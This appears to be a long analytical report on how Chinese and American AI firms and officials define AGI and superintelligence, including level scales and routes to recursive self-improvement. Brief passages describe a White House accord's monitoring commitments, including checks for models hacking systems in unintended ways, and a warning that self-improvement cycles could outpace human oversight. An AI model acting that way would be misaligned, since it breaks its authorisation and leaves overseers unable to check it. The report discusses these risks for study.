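"Average human level across a range of abilities" can refer to an AI's mean score or to its score on each ability. Suppose the average person scores 50 on each of three tests, and an AI scores 95, 90 and 10. The AI's mean of 65 is above the human average, so it qualifies as AGI if only the mean counts, but not if it has to reach 50 on every test. On either reading, AGI would be well short of the best human specialists, leaving a lot of room for more capable systems.

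Zhipu had already described what might fill that room. At a conference in December 2024 its chief operating officer, Zhang Fan, spoke about the company's route to AGI, and 量子位 (2024), a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, summarised the five levels into which Zhipu divided it:

1. Language, which Zhipu thought its models already handled very well.
2. Solving complex problems, an ability that had begun to appear in models such as OpenAI's o1.
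3. Using tools, including the screens of phones, computers and even cars, as a person would.
4. Self-learning.
5. Surpassing humans (超越人类), when AI would be able to investigate ultimate questions such as the laws of science and the origin of the world.

Zhipu counted all five levels as levels of AGI, even though the top one is clearly beyond human ability. If AGI began at the average human level, as in the view Zhang Peng mentioned, level five would be far past the threshold. Zhipu's "AGI" therefore includes at least part of what Wu calls ASI, and someone who knew only that Zhipu was aiming at AGI would underestimate how far its plans went.

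Later statements kept the same vocabulary. After Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January 2026, Tang Jie announced a unit called X-Lab to explore new model architectures and "cognitive paradigms", which TechNode (2026) connects with the company's long-term AGI roadmap. According to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, in July 2026 he presented a plan in which AI systems would create new knowledge by training against each other, and safety constraints would grow stronger as the models did. Tang said that AI was moving from perception to understanding and reasoning, and that AGI would come next. An AI that reliably produced new knowledge would already be ahead of people in some respects, but he did not give that level of ability a separate name.

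### Whether Alibaba was first

Alibaba was not the first of these companies to look beyond human-level AI, at least in the broadest sense. Wu presented his roadmap nine months after Zhang Fan's speech, and it closely matches Zhipu's scheme. Zhipu's levels one and two cover the conversation and reasoning in Wu's first stage, and level three covers the tool use in his second. Wu's third stage combines self-learning and surpassing humans, which are Zhipu's levels four and five. For surpassing humans, Zhipu uses 超越人类 and Wu uses the nearly identical 超越人.

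This doesn't show that Wu borrowed from Zhipu. The idea that a machine might learn to improve itself and then overtake people goes back to Good in 1965, and five-level scales of AI were common in 2024.

Wu gave the stage beyond human ability a separate name, superintelligence, and built his company's roadmap around it, while Zhipu treated it as part of AGI. It is less clear whether Wu was the first to use the name. A slide deck by Tang on the website of Tsinghua KEG, his university research group, is titled "Super intelligence". The deck is undated, and at least one of its slides is about AGI and credits OpenAI with leading research on it. Tsinghua KEG's slides for Tang's 2024 talk at a machine-learning conference are titled "The ChatGLM's Road to AGI", after Zhipu's chatbot. Neither title shows whether Zhipu had made superintelligence a goal before Wu did.

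OpenAI introduced the related term "superalignment" in 2023 for the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Tang's plan for safety constraints that grow with a model's abilities is similar. But he presented it ten months after Wu's speech, so it doesn't show that Zhipu was first.

### MiniMax's definition and its limits

MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes models for text, video and audio. Mars Xue, a vice president, said in a speech at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum that the company has defined AGI since its founding in 2022 as an agent that can pass "generalized Turing Tests" (Xue, 2026). In the original test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. MiniMax's version also covers images, video and sound, because people communicate through all of them.

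A test like this can't measure anything above human level. The machine passes if the judge mistakes it for a person, so being better than a person doesn't help. It could even fail for being too good, since instantly multiplying two twenty-digit numbers would reveal that it was a machine.

Xue's scale of progress goes further than his definition. At L1 a model can chat and answer simple questions, at L2 it can reason, and at L3 it can plan a task and deliver the finished result. At L4 it can innovate, and at L5 it could run a complex organisation like the chief executive of a corporate group. OpenAI shared a scale with the same five steps internally in 2024. Most people have never invented anything important or run a large company, so a machine could pass for human and still fall short of L4. But some people do both, so no single level requires ability beyond that of every human. No individual,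 however, could match the range of a system that reached L5 in every field at once.

Xue then brought up superintelligence himself, saying that MiniMax's mission was "not to become a super-intelligent machine or system" but to share the benefits of AI with everyone. Wu, by contrast, told investors and customers that Alibaba was preparing for ASI. However, it wouldn't be safe to treat Xue's statement as a promise to stop at human-level AI.

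The published text comes from a recording that Xue didn't review, and it contains errors, such as "financial model research" where he must have said "foundation model". He was also contrasting two reasons for building AI, and had just explained that a model capable of innovation would start by helping to develop its own successor.

### Tencent, Moonshot, ByteDance and Baidu

At a Tencent event in Beijing in June 2026, Yao Shunyu said his "personal goal" was for China to have a long-term AGI organisation, according to NDTV, which cites CNBC. He said it would need basic research, product development and frontier exploration. The remark carries some weight because Yao was speaking as Tencent's chief AI scientist beside one of its senior executives, but he did not present the goal as the company's. He described an institution that would work on AGI for years, and did not say what the resulting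 AI should be able to do.

The emphasis on an organisation fits what Yao had said on a panel in January. According to the summary in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he named chips, weak demand from business customers and a shortage of people willing to bet on entirely new paradigms as obstacles for China. A laboratory with secure long-term support could give such people somewhere to work. At the June event he also suggested that China's advantage might lie in smaller, efficient models that handle everyday tasks reliably, so he evidently saw no conflict between pursuing AGI and selling practical products.

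The evidence for Moonshot's goal is second-hand. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, told Thompson in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that the company gives its goal as "AGI and globalization". He didn't say when Moonshot stated this or how it defines AGI. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms are more "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is achievable soon) than most people believe, so Moonshot's own statement might be less emphatic than his summary.

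Thompson also reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Zhipu defines level five as surpassing humans, while MiniMax defines it as running an organisation. A Chinese company's stated aim of reaching L5 is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says which scale it is using.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, started a long-term AGI research project called Seed Edge in January 2025. Soon afterwards it hired Wu Yonghui, a former research vice president at Google DeepMind, to lead research at its Seed laboratory. Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, was more reserved about AGI. At a conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that he wanted AI to be as smart as a human, but that current models were far from it and AGI was more than ten years away. This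 is too little evidence to tell whether either company has plans for a stage beyond AGI.

| Company | Speaker and setting | Date | Named goal | Stage beyond AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, interview | July 2024 | AGI | not named |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, leaked transcript | May 2026 | AGI | expects AI to exceed human knowledge, but gives no separate stage |
| Zhipu | Zhang Fan, speech | December 2024 | AGI | "surpassing humans", as the top level of AGI |
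| Zhipu | Tang Jie, company plan | July 2026 | AGI | not named |
| MiniMax | Mars Xue, speech | 2026 | AGI, with benefits for everyone | declines superintelligence as a mission |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, company event | June 2026 | a long-term AGI organisation (personal goal) | not named |
| Moonshot | Martin Chorzempa's summary | September 2026 | AGI and globalisation | not named |
| ByteDance | Seed Edge project | January 2025 | long-term AGI research | unclear |
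| Baidu | Robin Li, conference | May 2024 | AI as smart as a human | unclear |

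## How US companies and officials use AGI and superintelligence

Among the leading Chinese AI companies, only Alibaba has built a public roadmap around superintelligence by name. At least three American companies named it as a goal before Wu's September 2025 speech: Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024, OpenAI in January 2025 and Meta in the summer of 2025. These earlier statements contradict the claim that American laboratories stop at AGI while China looks past it. People probably still make this claim because OpenAI, the best known of the three, describes its mission in terms of AGI.

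### OpenAI's mission and its aim

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, and The Next Web reported on it that month in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It uses the term "AGI" twelve times without mentioning superintelligence.

"Outperform" in OpenAI's charter sets a standard above human parity, but the definition doesn't specify which humans the system has to beat. OpenAI's AGI is already superintelligence in the usual sense if the comparison is with the best accountants, lawyers and engineers, but well short of it if the comparison is with the average worker. The charter also doesn't limit the work to mental tasks. Nursing and plumbing are economically valuable, so a highly intelligent model without a robot body might still not qualify.

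The company has also used looser definitions. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* repeats a TechCrunch report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on another definition, AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. The profit test is the easiest of the three to check, but it has the least to do with intelligence. A decent assistant would pass if it made $100 in profit from each of a billion users. The test would also exclude a system that outperformed every living scientist if its owner gave it away.

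In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he called the first AGI just one point along a continuum of intelligence. In December 2024, according to Time, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people expected and matter much less, with "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence" after it. This is close to Wu's remark, made nine months later, that AGI is a new beginning.

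In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was starting to aim past it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". VentureBeat (2025) dates the post to 5 January, more than eight months before Wu's speech. Altman didn't define superintelligence, but he described tools that could speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people can manage alone. Wu later made a similar division, with AGI taking over routine work and ASI making the discoveries.

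In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. A newsletter on the essay, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI is, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company." In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), published that December, he wrote that he thought the company was almost certain to build superintelligence within another decade.

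In April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. He used "superintelligence" once, to warn of a future in which a handful of companies control it. In the next sentence, he proposed to avoid this by giving as many people as possible access to "truly general AI". The two terms seem to refer to much the same technology here, so his return to "AGI" is not evidence of a retreat from superintelligence. Three months later, he was still calling superintelligent AI "hugely positive" for the world (Fortune, 2026).

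### Other American companies

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024. He and his co-founders announced that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and product. No Chinese company in the record had made such a narrow commitment by then.

News of a Meta laboratory dedicated to superintelligence broke in June 2025, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman*. On 30 July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals, and he contrasted this with companies that, in his view, wanted to direct the technology centrally towards automating work. "Personal" describes who would have the AI and what they would use it for. Zuckerberg set no threshold for how capable it had to be. He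 used the phrase again in an essay of August 2026. *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (2026), by the technology writer Michael Parekh, compares that essay with other American ones. Most of the American writers in Parekh's survey name loss of control as the main danger, while Zuckerberg names concentration of power and proposes to remedy it by distributing personal superintelligence to billions of people.

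Microsoft took up the term "superintelligence" after Wu did, but a day before Wu's Wuzhen speech. On 6 November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence". He meant very advanced AI that always serves people, has limited autonomy and focuses on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) lists the phrase among the alternatives to AGI. That seems right, because Suleyman wants to limit generality, while most people who use "superintelligence" assume that it is general.

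Anthropic mostly avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he found "AGI" imprecise and loaded with science fiction, and preferred "powerful AI". He described powerful AI as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic's infrequent use of "superintelligence" is therefore a poor guide to how capable the company expects AI to become.

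### The government's "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their official communications. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order covers letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes. It imposes nothing on private companies and has no penalties. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law.

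The statute's definition is broad, covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. Spam filters and software that recommends films both meet this definition, so the executive branch's term "Super Intelligence" now covers them.

Trump explained the new name at the signing by telling reporters, "It's not artificial," according to Financial Express' *Trump renames AI to 'Super Intelligence'*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes him considering "extreme" and "superior" intelligence before choosing "super" as the best and simplest word. He wanted a better name for the whole technology and was not referring to a threshold of ability.

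The term may get a more specific meaning, because the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", though only Congress can put one into law. Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) quotes a post Trump wrote on the day the 60 days ran out, which said that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, would soon make the term mandatory. Maalaimalar, a Tamil newspaper, reported that the SEC had not published any proposed rule and that the September order doesn't bind independent regulators.

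Trump and six technology executives also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is a voluntary, one-page agreement in which companies that develop advanced models commit to four layers of control:

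- monitoring a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's four commitments apply to the models that companies already train, and none depends on a model being smarter than people. The accord's title follows Trump's new name for AI. Whether a company signed therefore doesn't show whether it is trying to build superintelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his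 'super intelligence' accord*, although Microsoft has a team devoted to superintelligence.

At the same event, Musk used "superintelligence" in its older sense, to mean a future technology. He said that once there were robots and superintelligence, everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone in the room then had. The order signed that day instead applied the word to technology that agencies already used.

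Members of Congress had also used the older sense. Weeks before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar filed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause development until a regulator had written rules, Parekh reports. Under the order's definition, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would cover even spam filters. The order can't change what a bill means, but comparing American and Chinese documents by counting the word will give misleading results for anything published after September 2026.

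### Three ways to rank AI

Google DeepMind, an American-owned laboratory, published a scale of AI levels, unlike the companies that picked a single word. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues, grades AI from level zero, no AI, to level five, "superhuman", and calls general systems at the top level artificial superintelligence. The paper appeared almost two years before Wu presented his stages.

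The press first reported OpenAI's five-level scale in July 2024, and MiniMax's L1 to L5 resembles it. Both American scales look similar to Wu's, since each starts with something like a chatbot and ends with a far more capable system, but they sort systems by different criteria.

| Scheme | Levels, from lowest to highest | What moves a system up | Where AGI falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, 2025 | learning from humans; assisting humans; surpassing humans through self-iteration | mainly the source of its learning | around the end of stage two |
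| OpenAI, 2024 | chatbots; reasoners; agents; innovators; organisations | mainly autonomy, meaning how large a piece of work it can handle | not marked |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | no AI; emerging; competent; expert; virtuoso; superhuman | performance against skilled adults | any general system from "emerging" upwards |

In DeepMind's levels of AGI, a competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels, graded narrow and general systems separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their table, which lists the Go program AlphaGo as a virtuoso narrow AI and virtuoso general AI as not yet achieved.

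DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" defines its levels by what a system can do, not how it does it. A system could therefore use the methods of Wu's third stage and still rank low on DeepMind's scale. The top levels of the two scales match only if Wu is right that those methods will make AI surpass people.

Measuring a system against skilled adults by percentile is hard because someone has to decide which tasks to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Until people agree on such a list, two laboratories can use the same levels and still rate the same model differently.

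### A stricter standard for superintelligence

In June 2026 a group at Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on what might happen after AGI. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. Legg helped write both this report and the 2023 document, which required a superintelligence to beat every individual. The new definition requires it to beat a group the size of an entire research field or a large corporation.

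The bar is high partly because many copies of an AI can run at once. Comparing a million copies with one person would be odd, so Genewein and colleagues compare collectives of copies with collectives of people.

They also give the experts only the technology that existed in 2010. People with better tools can do more, so a standard based on human performance rises as technology improves. Without a cut-off date, a team of experts could in principle match any ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the problem. They considered defining ASI instead as a system that gains practically nothing from the addition of a large group of people. They thought this definition might be considerably harder to meet, and kept the comparison with experts.

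To explain what "more intelligent" means across so many tasks, they borrow a formula that Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the authors, published in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the AI, μ is a task and V is the AI's expected reward on that task. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the task. The sum covers every task that a program can describe, and each extra bit of K halves a task's weight. An AI that is fairly good at everything scores much higher than one that is perfect at Go and useless elsewhere, because Go is a very small part of the sum.

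Nobody can calculate this score, because no program can work out K for every task. Genewein and colleagues use it to argue that intelligence is a continuum, with AGI and ASI as regions on it and no natural border between them. "Universal AI", at the far end, is an ideal agent that gets the best possible score and that no real computer can run. If they are right, Liang Wenfeng's view that AGI will arrive without a critical point is sensible.

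The paper describes four ways to get from AGI to ASI, which could happen together: more computing power, a new kind of AI, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. For computing power, it multiplies three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms, to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. It treats the effect of this growth on AI's abilities as much less certain. If each step up in ability needs ten times as much effective computing power as the last, tenfold growth each year would produce one step a year, which is far from an explosion.

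### The same standard in Shanghai

This standard reached China within weeks. ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026), a discussion note from July, has the same title in Chinese and acknowledges that it is based on the DeepMind team's research. Its ASI must outperform large organisations made up of tens of thousands of top human experts, over a period of years. Yang Yanqing, who directs the ShanghaiTech centre behind the note, published a short English version in August with An Xu, Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*

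The ShanghaiTech note warns about the moving target but leaves out the 2010 cut-off that was meant to keep the target fixed. This omission matters more every year as AI improves. By 2030 a team of top experts would presumably have very good AI, so without the cut-off a system would have to outdo the experts and their AI working together.

The note also uses the same Chinese term, 通用人工智能, for both AGI, a system at the human median, and universal AI, the theoretical maximum that no machine can reach. English abbreviations beside the characters distinguish the two. Without them, a reader could mistake AGI, at the lower end of the scale, for universal AI at the top.

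Yang and An open their article by claiming that the world's leading institutions and technology companies are turning from AGI towards ASI. Their article is weak evidence for a distinctively Chinese vision of superintelligence, because the definition they use came from Google.

### Four test cases

A system that proved theorems better than any living mathematician but did nothing else well would be a superhuman narrow AI on DeepMind's 2023 scale, and the 2026 report would not count it as ASI. It wouldn't be AGI under OpenAI's charter either, because mathematics is a small part of paid work. It would also fit poorly into OpenAI's five levels, since it looks like an innovator, level four, but may be unable to carry out ordinary tasks on its own, which is level three. Suleyman's usage allows for superintelligence in a single field, so the system might qualify at Microsoft. Such a system is no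 longer far-fetched. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI produced in one batch. These results are strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but they give little indication of how near general superintelligence is.

A system at the human median is an AGI by DeepMind's 2026 definition. Whether a million copies of it working together are an ASI depends on what they can do that tens of thousands of experts can't. The copies could easily do more work. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 years of work, and a million copies would do the same amount in under four months, even at human speed.

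Running more copies of an AGI may not produce superintelligence, though. The median adult can't do research mathematics, and a million median adults might not be able to either, however well they cooperated. Copies of one system also tend to share its blind spots. Some work has to happen in order, and if a ten-year project includes two years of steps that nobody can speed up or run in parallel, no number of copies will finish it in one year, roughly the speed the DeepMind standard requires.

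The ShanghaiTech paper is more hopeful, arguing that even if single models stalled at AGI, millions of them could form a collective superintelligence, because copies can share what they have learned directly instead of putting it into words. That would make coordination much easier, but it wouldn't help if none of the copies could solve the hard part of a problem. This objection doesn't apply to Amodei's "powerful AI", since each copy is better than a Nobel Prize winner. It might well meet DeepMind's standard for ASI, the strictest of those discussed here, although its name includes neither "general" nor "super". In Wu's roadmap, a million agents that carry out goals set by people are still in stage two, whatever they achieve together.

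The next system improves itself but stays below human level, because each round of improvement adds less than the one before. It improves itself as in Wu's third stage, but doesn't surpass humans as that stage requires. DeepMind's levels don't depend on whether a system improves itself, so this one would be an emerging AGI at most.

Academic scales differ on where they place self-improving AI. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts "Self-Improving AI" at level two on a scale from zero to four, below both "Baby AGI" and "Full AGI". Among other conditions, a system at this level must keep improving for seven days in a row in at least one domain. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reserves self-improvement without human intervention for the highest of its three levels, "Ultimate AGI", along with abilities far beyond those of humans. Wu's roadmap has the same structure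 as this second scale.

The lower placement is more useful. A weak system can improve itself a little, as Alibaba's Qwen experiments suggest, and human researchers can build a strong one without any self-improvement. A company that announces its AI has begun to improve itself is describing how the AI trains, and only performance tests can establish how capable it is.

Genewein and colleagues judge the best models of late 2026 superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. Their examples of superhuman work include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, neither of which a median adult can do. They withhold the name "AGI" because they require median adult performance on most cognitive tasks, and a model's abilities can be very uneven.

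It is unclear whether the models count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, because much paid work is physical and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. On OpenAI's five-level scale, the same models are agents that have begun to act as innovators in mathematics. Wu placed AI in stage two in 2025, and Alibaba's claims about Qwen would move it slightly towards stage three. US agencies have been ordered to use the term "Super Intelligence" for a model that DeepMind's researchers don't yet consider AGI.

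## Self-improvement through software or through the physical world

Researchers in both countries describe two main ways in which AI could pass human level. On the software route, AI does the work of AI research, and each better model helps build the next. This is what most people mean by recursive self-improvement (RSI). On the physical route, AI learns things nobody has written down through robots, factories and other contact with the world. Wu's self-iteration stage belongs mainly to the physical route, although Alibaba's experiments in 2026 started with software.

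Qian argues that American laboratories lean towards the software route and Chinese scientists towards the physical one. Her evidence about the scientists is good. But by late 2026 Chinese companies were openly pursuing the software route too. One of them was the company whose chief executive provides her main example of the physical route.

### How each route would work

Suppose a model proposes a change to the way models learn. It writes the code, trains a small test model and compares it with one trained the old way. If the change helps, engineers use it to train the next large model, which is then better at proposing changes. The cycle happens entirely on computers, so a laboratory can run many trials at once and finish the small ones in hours.

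Some kinds of self-improvement don't fit this description. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on the limits of self-improving systems, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the stricter idea that recursive self-improvement (RSI) must expand a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance at a task. A program that trains itself to play better chess doesn't meet this standard, but one that finds a better way to train programs may.

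The physical route starts from information that text on the internet doesn't contain, such as how hard a household robot gripped a glass when it broke it while loading a dishwasher. The company uses the robot's sensor record to train a better model, and every robot of the same kind receives the update. Collecting this data is slow because an hour of robot experience takes an hour, although thousands of robots can work in parallel and simulations can replace some of them.

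None of this teaches the AI to do AI research, and neither does Wu's car data. The physical route can lead past human level only if physical experience teaches skills that carry over to most other tasks, or if AI eventually uses that experience to redesign its own training.

### Qian's evidence and her explanation

Qian cites Amodei for the American side. In January 2026, he described a cycle in which AI that is good enough at coding and research produces the next generation of models. She also cites Altman's 2028 target for fully automated AI that builds its own successor. Her first Chinese example is an interview with Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who wanted to build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The model would train on the results of its actions, then act again.

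Qian finds parts of Zhang's loop in statements by many other people and institutions in China:

| Speaker | Position on the path to AGI |
|---|---|
| Yan Junjie, chief executive of MiniMax | AGI is inherently multimodal, meaning that it handles images and sound as well as text |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, will become the main path in 2026 |
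| Wang Zhongyuan, director of BAAI | interaction with people in the real physical world is a key ability for AGI |
| Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner | embodied AI is crucial for understanding the physical world, but large models will remain the foundation |
| Zhang Bo, Tsinghua University | AI interacts first with people through language, then with virtual worlds, and finally with the physical world |
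| Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | embodied interaction is the final stage |
| Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University | AGI must perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world |

These statements don't all support the physical route equally. A company can build a multimodal model from videos without owning a robot, and a world model is also software. Wang and Zheng make the clearest case for contact with the physical world. Zhang Bo and Zhou put embodiment last, so much progress could happen in software first. Qian acknowledges much of this variety and describes Zhipu as treating coding agents as central.

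State-funded institutes have tried a version of the physical route across the whole city of Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a platform that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced in 2021. Its immediate purpose was to spread AI through Wuhan's industry and science. A Peking University institute, with Zhu Songchun as chief scientist, later added a "large-scale social simulator". The developers hoped that AI would help manage the city, learn from what people did there and become more general as a result.

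Wuhan is good evidence that Chinese institutions take the idea seriously enough to fund it, but much weaker evidence that it works. The city's AI computing centre had reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024, but that figure measures adoption, and AI can be useful to companies without learning anything general from them. The simulator also makes the distinction between the software and physical routes less clear. One of its developers described a virtual society of millions of people in a realistic 3D environment, so an AI that learns there is learning from software.

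Qian attributes the difference between the countries to their resources. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, which would be a central problem if automated coding were the main path to AGI. But China has a large manufacturing base and many places to put robots to work. These become advantages under a theory that gives more weight to factories and physical data, and the theory's longer timeline gives China's chip industry time to improve. She thinks sincere belief in the theory and the government's emphasis on practical uses also contributed. She applies the same reasoning to the United States, which has plenty of chips and less manufacturing.

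This probably explains some of the recent enthusiasm, but not where the idea came from, since Zhang Bo was a pioneer of embodied AI in China in the 1980s, decades before the present chip shortage. Scarce chips can also push a company towards the software route. If a laboratory can't buy more processors, AI that gets more work out of the existing ones is especially valuable, and Zhipu has used its models this way.

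### Chinese support for the software route

Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Luo Fuli, lead developer of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be AI's biggest trend over the next year. She saw an "implementable and actionable path" to it. She was speaking at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event, to an audience that included major policymakers and investors.

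Zhipu went further in September by planning to spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round on its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes the whole 60% as money for RSI, which overstates the commitment if some of it goes to ordinary model development.

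Zhipu's announcement says that each new GLM model will train in environments built by the one before it. The plan has three parts:

- Models will generate training data, partly by playing against each other. Rules, test runs, other models and human spot checks will filter the data.
- Agents will turn real-world tasks into training exercises, attempt them, and write the programs that check the answers.
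- Models will improve the software that trains and runs them.

Self-improvement through software does not require a robot. In November, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a critical pathway towards AGI, as Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*. Tang thought it could transform research and create new risks for human oversight. The usual worry is that a faster cycle leaves people less time to check each model before it helps build the next.

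Tang's position is hard to fit into a simple contrast between countries, because Qian's main example of the physical route, Zhang Peng, runs the same company. The two men may not disagree, since a company can use AI to improve its training software now and still expect to need robots later. Liang Wenfeng describes a route in that order in the leaked transcript.

The same overlap appears in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper that sets out five levels of self-improvement. The paper has authors from Tsinghua, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Qian cites people or projects from all three in her account of the physical route. Large institutions can support more than one line of research, so a statement by one famous scientist is a poor guide to what the rest of an institution is doing.

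Qian warned that Chinese laboratories might build something very like recursive self-improvement without calling it that, since automated coding is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. Zhipu has since started using the term. This supports her warning but weakens her claim that the laboratories have no incentive to talk about it.

In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao Shunyu says that researchers in China can reproduce a proven method within months, but that people don't know how to proceed with continual learning or long-term memory, or whether they are possible. Liang places continual learning among the steps before self-iteration.

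### What "Level 5" requires

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, which has not been peer reviewed, describes levels of AI self-improvement. At the lowest level, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself, and at later levels it decides what new information or experience it needs. At Level 5, it would keep refining its methods for improving AI. CNA reports that an improvement counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers doesn't qualify.

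Level 5 here describes how an AI develops, whereas the top levels of Zhipu's and MiniMax's scales describe how capable it is. A system could therefore reach Level 5 while still being far from superintelligence.

According to the paper, progress would vary a great deal by field, with a relatively clear path in software engineering and a much harder one in robotics and scientific discovery. This counts against the expectation that the physical route will be China's shortcut, and it fits Qian's point that a loop through the physical world would take longer to close. The paper gives no date for Level 5 and acknowledges that the cost of developing and testing new models could outweigh the gains.

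Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* cites an early experiment in which a system called A-Evolve-Training tried different training techniques on a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, it used the results to change its later experiments and modestly improved the model's benchmark scores. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, was unimpressed because systems have refined themselves in response to feedback for decades. He argued that real recursive self-improvement would also require AI to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

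Bentley is right that software depends on hardware, but recursive self-improvement can be important without including every input. If AI could design much better training methods for existing chips, its abilities could rise a long way before the chips became the limit.

### What Chinese laboratories have reported

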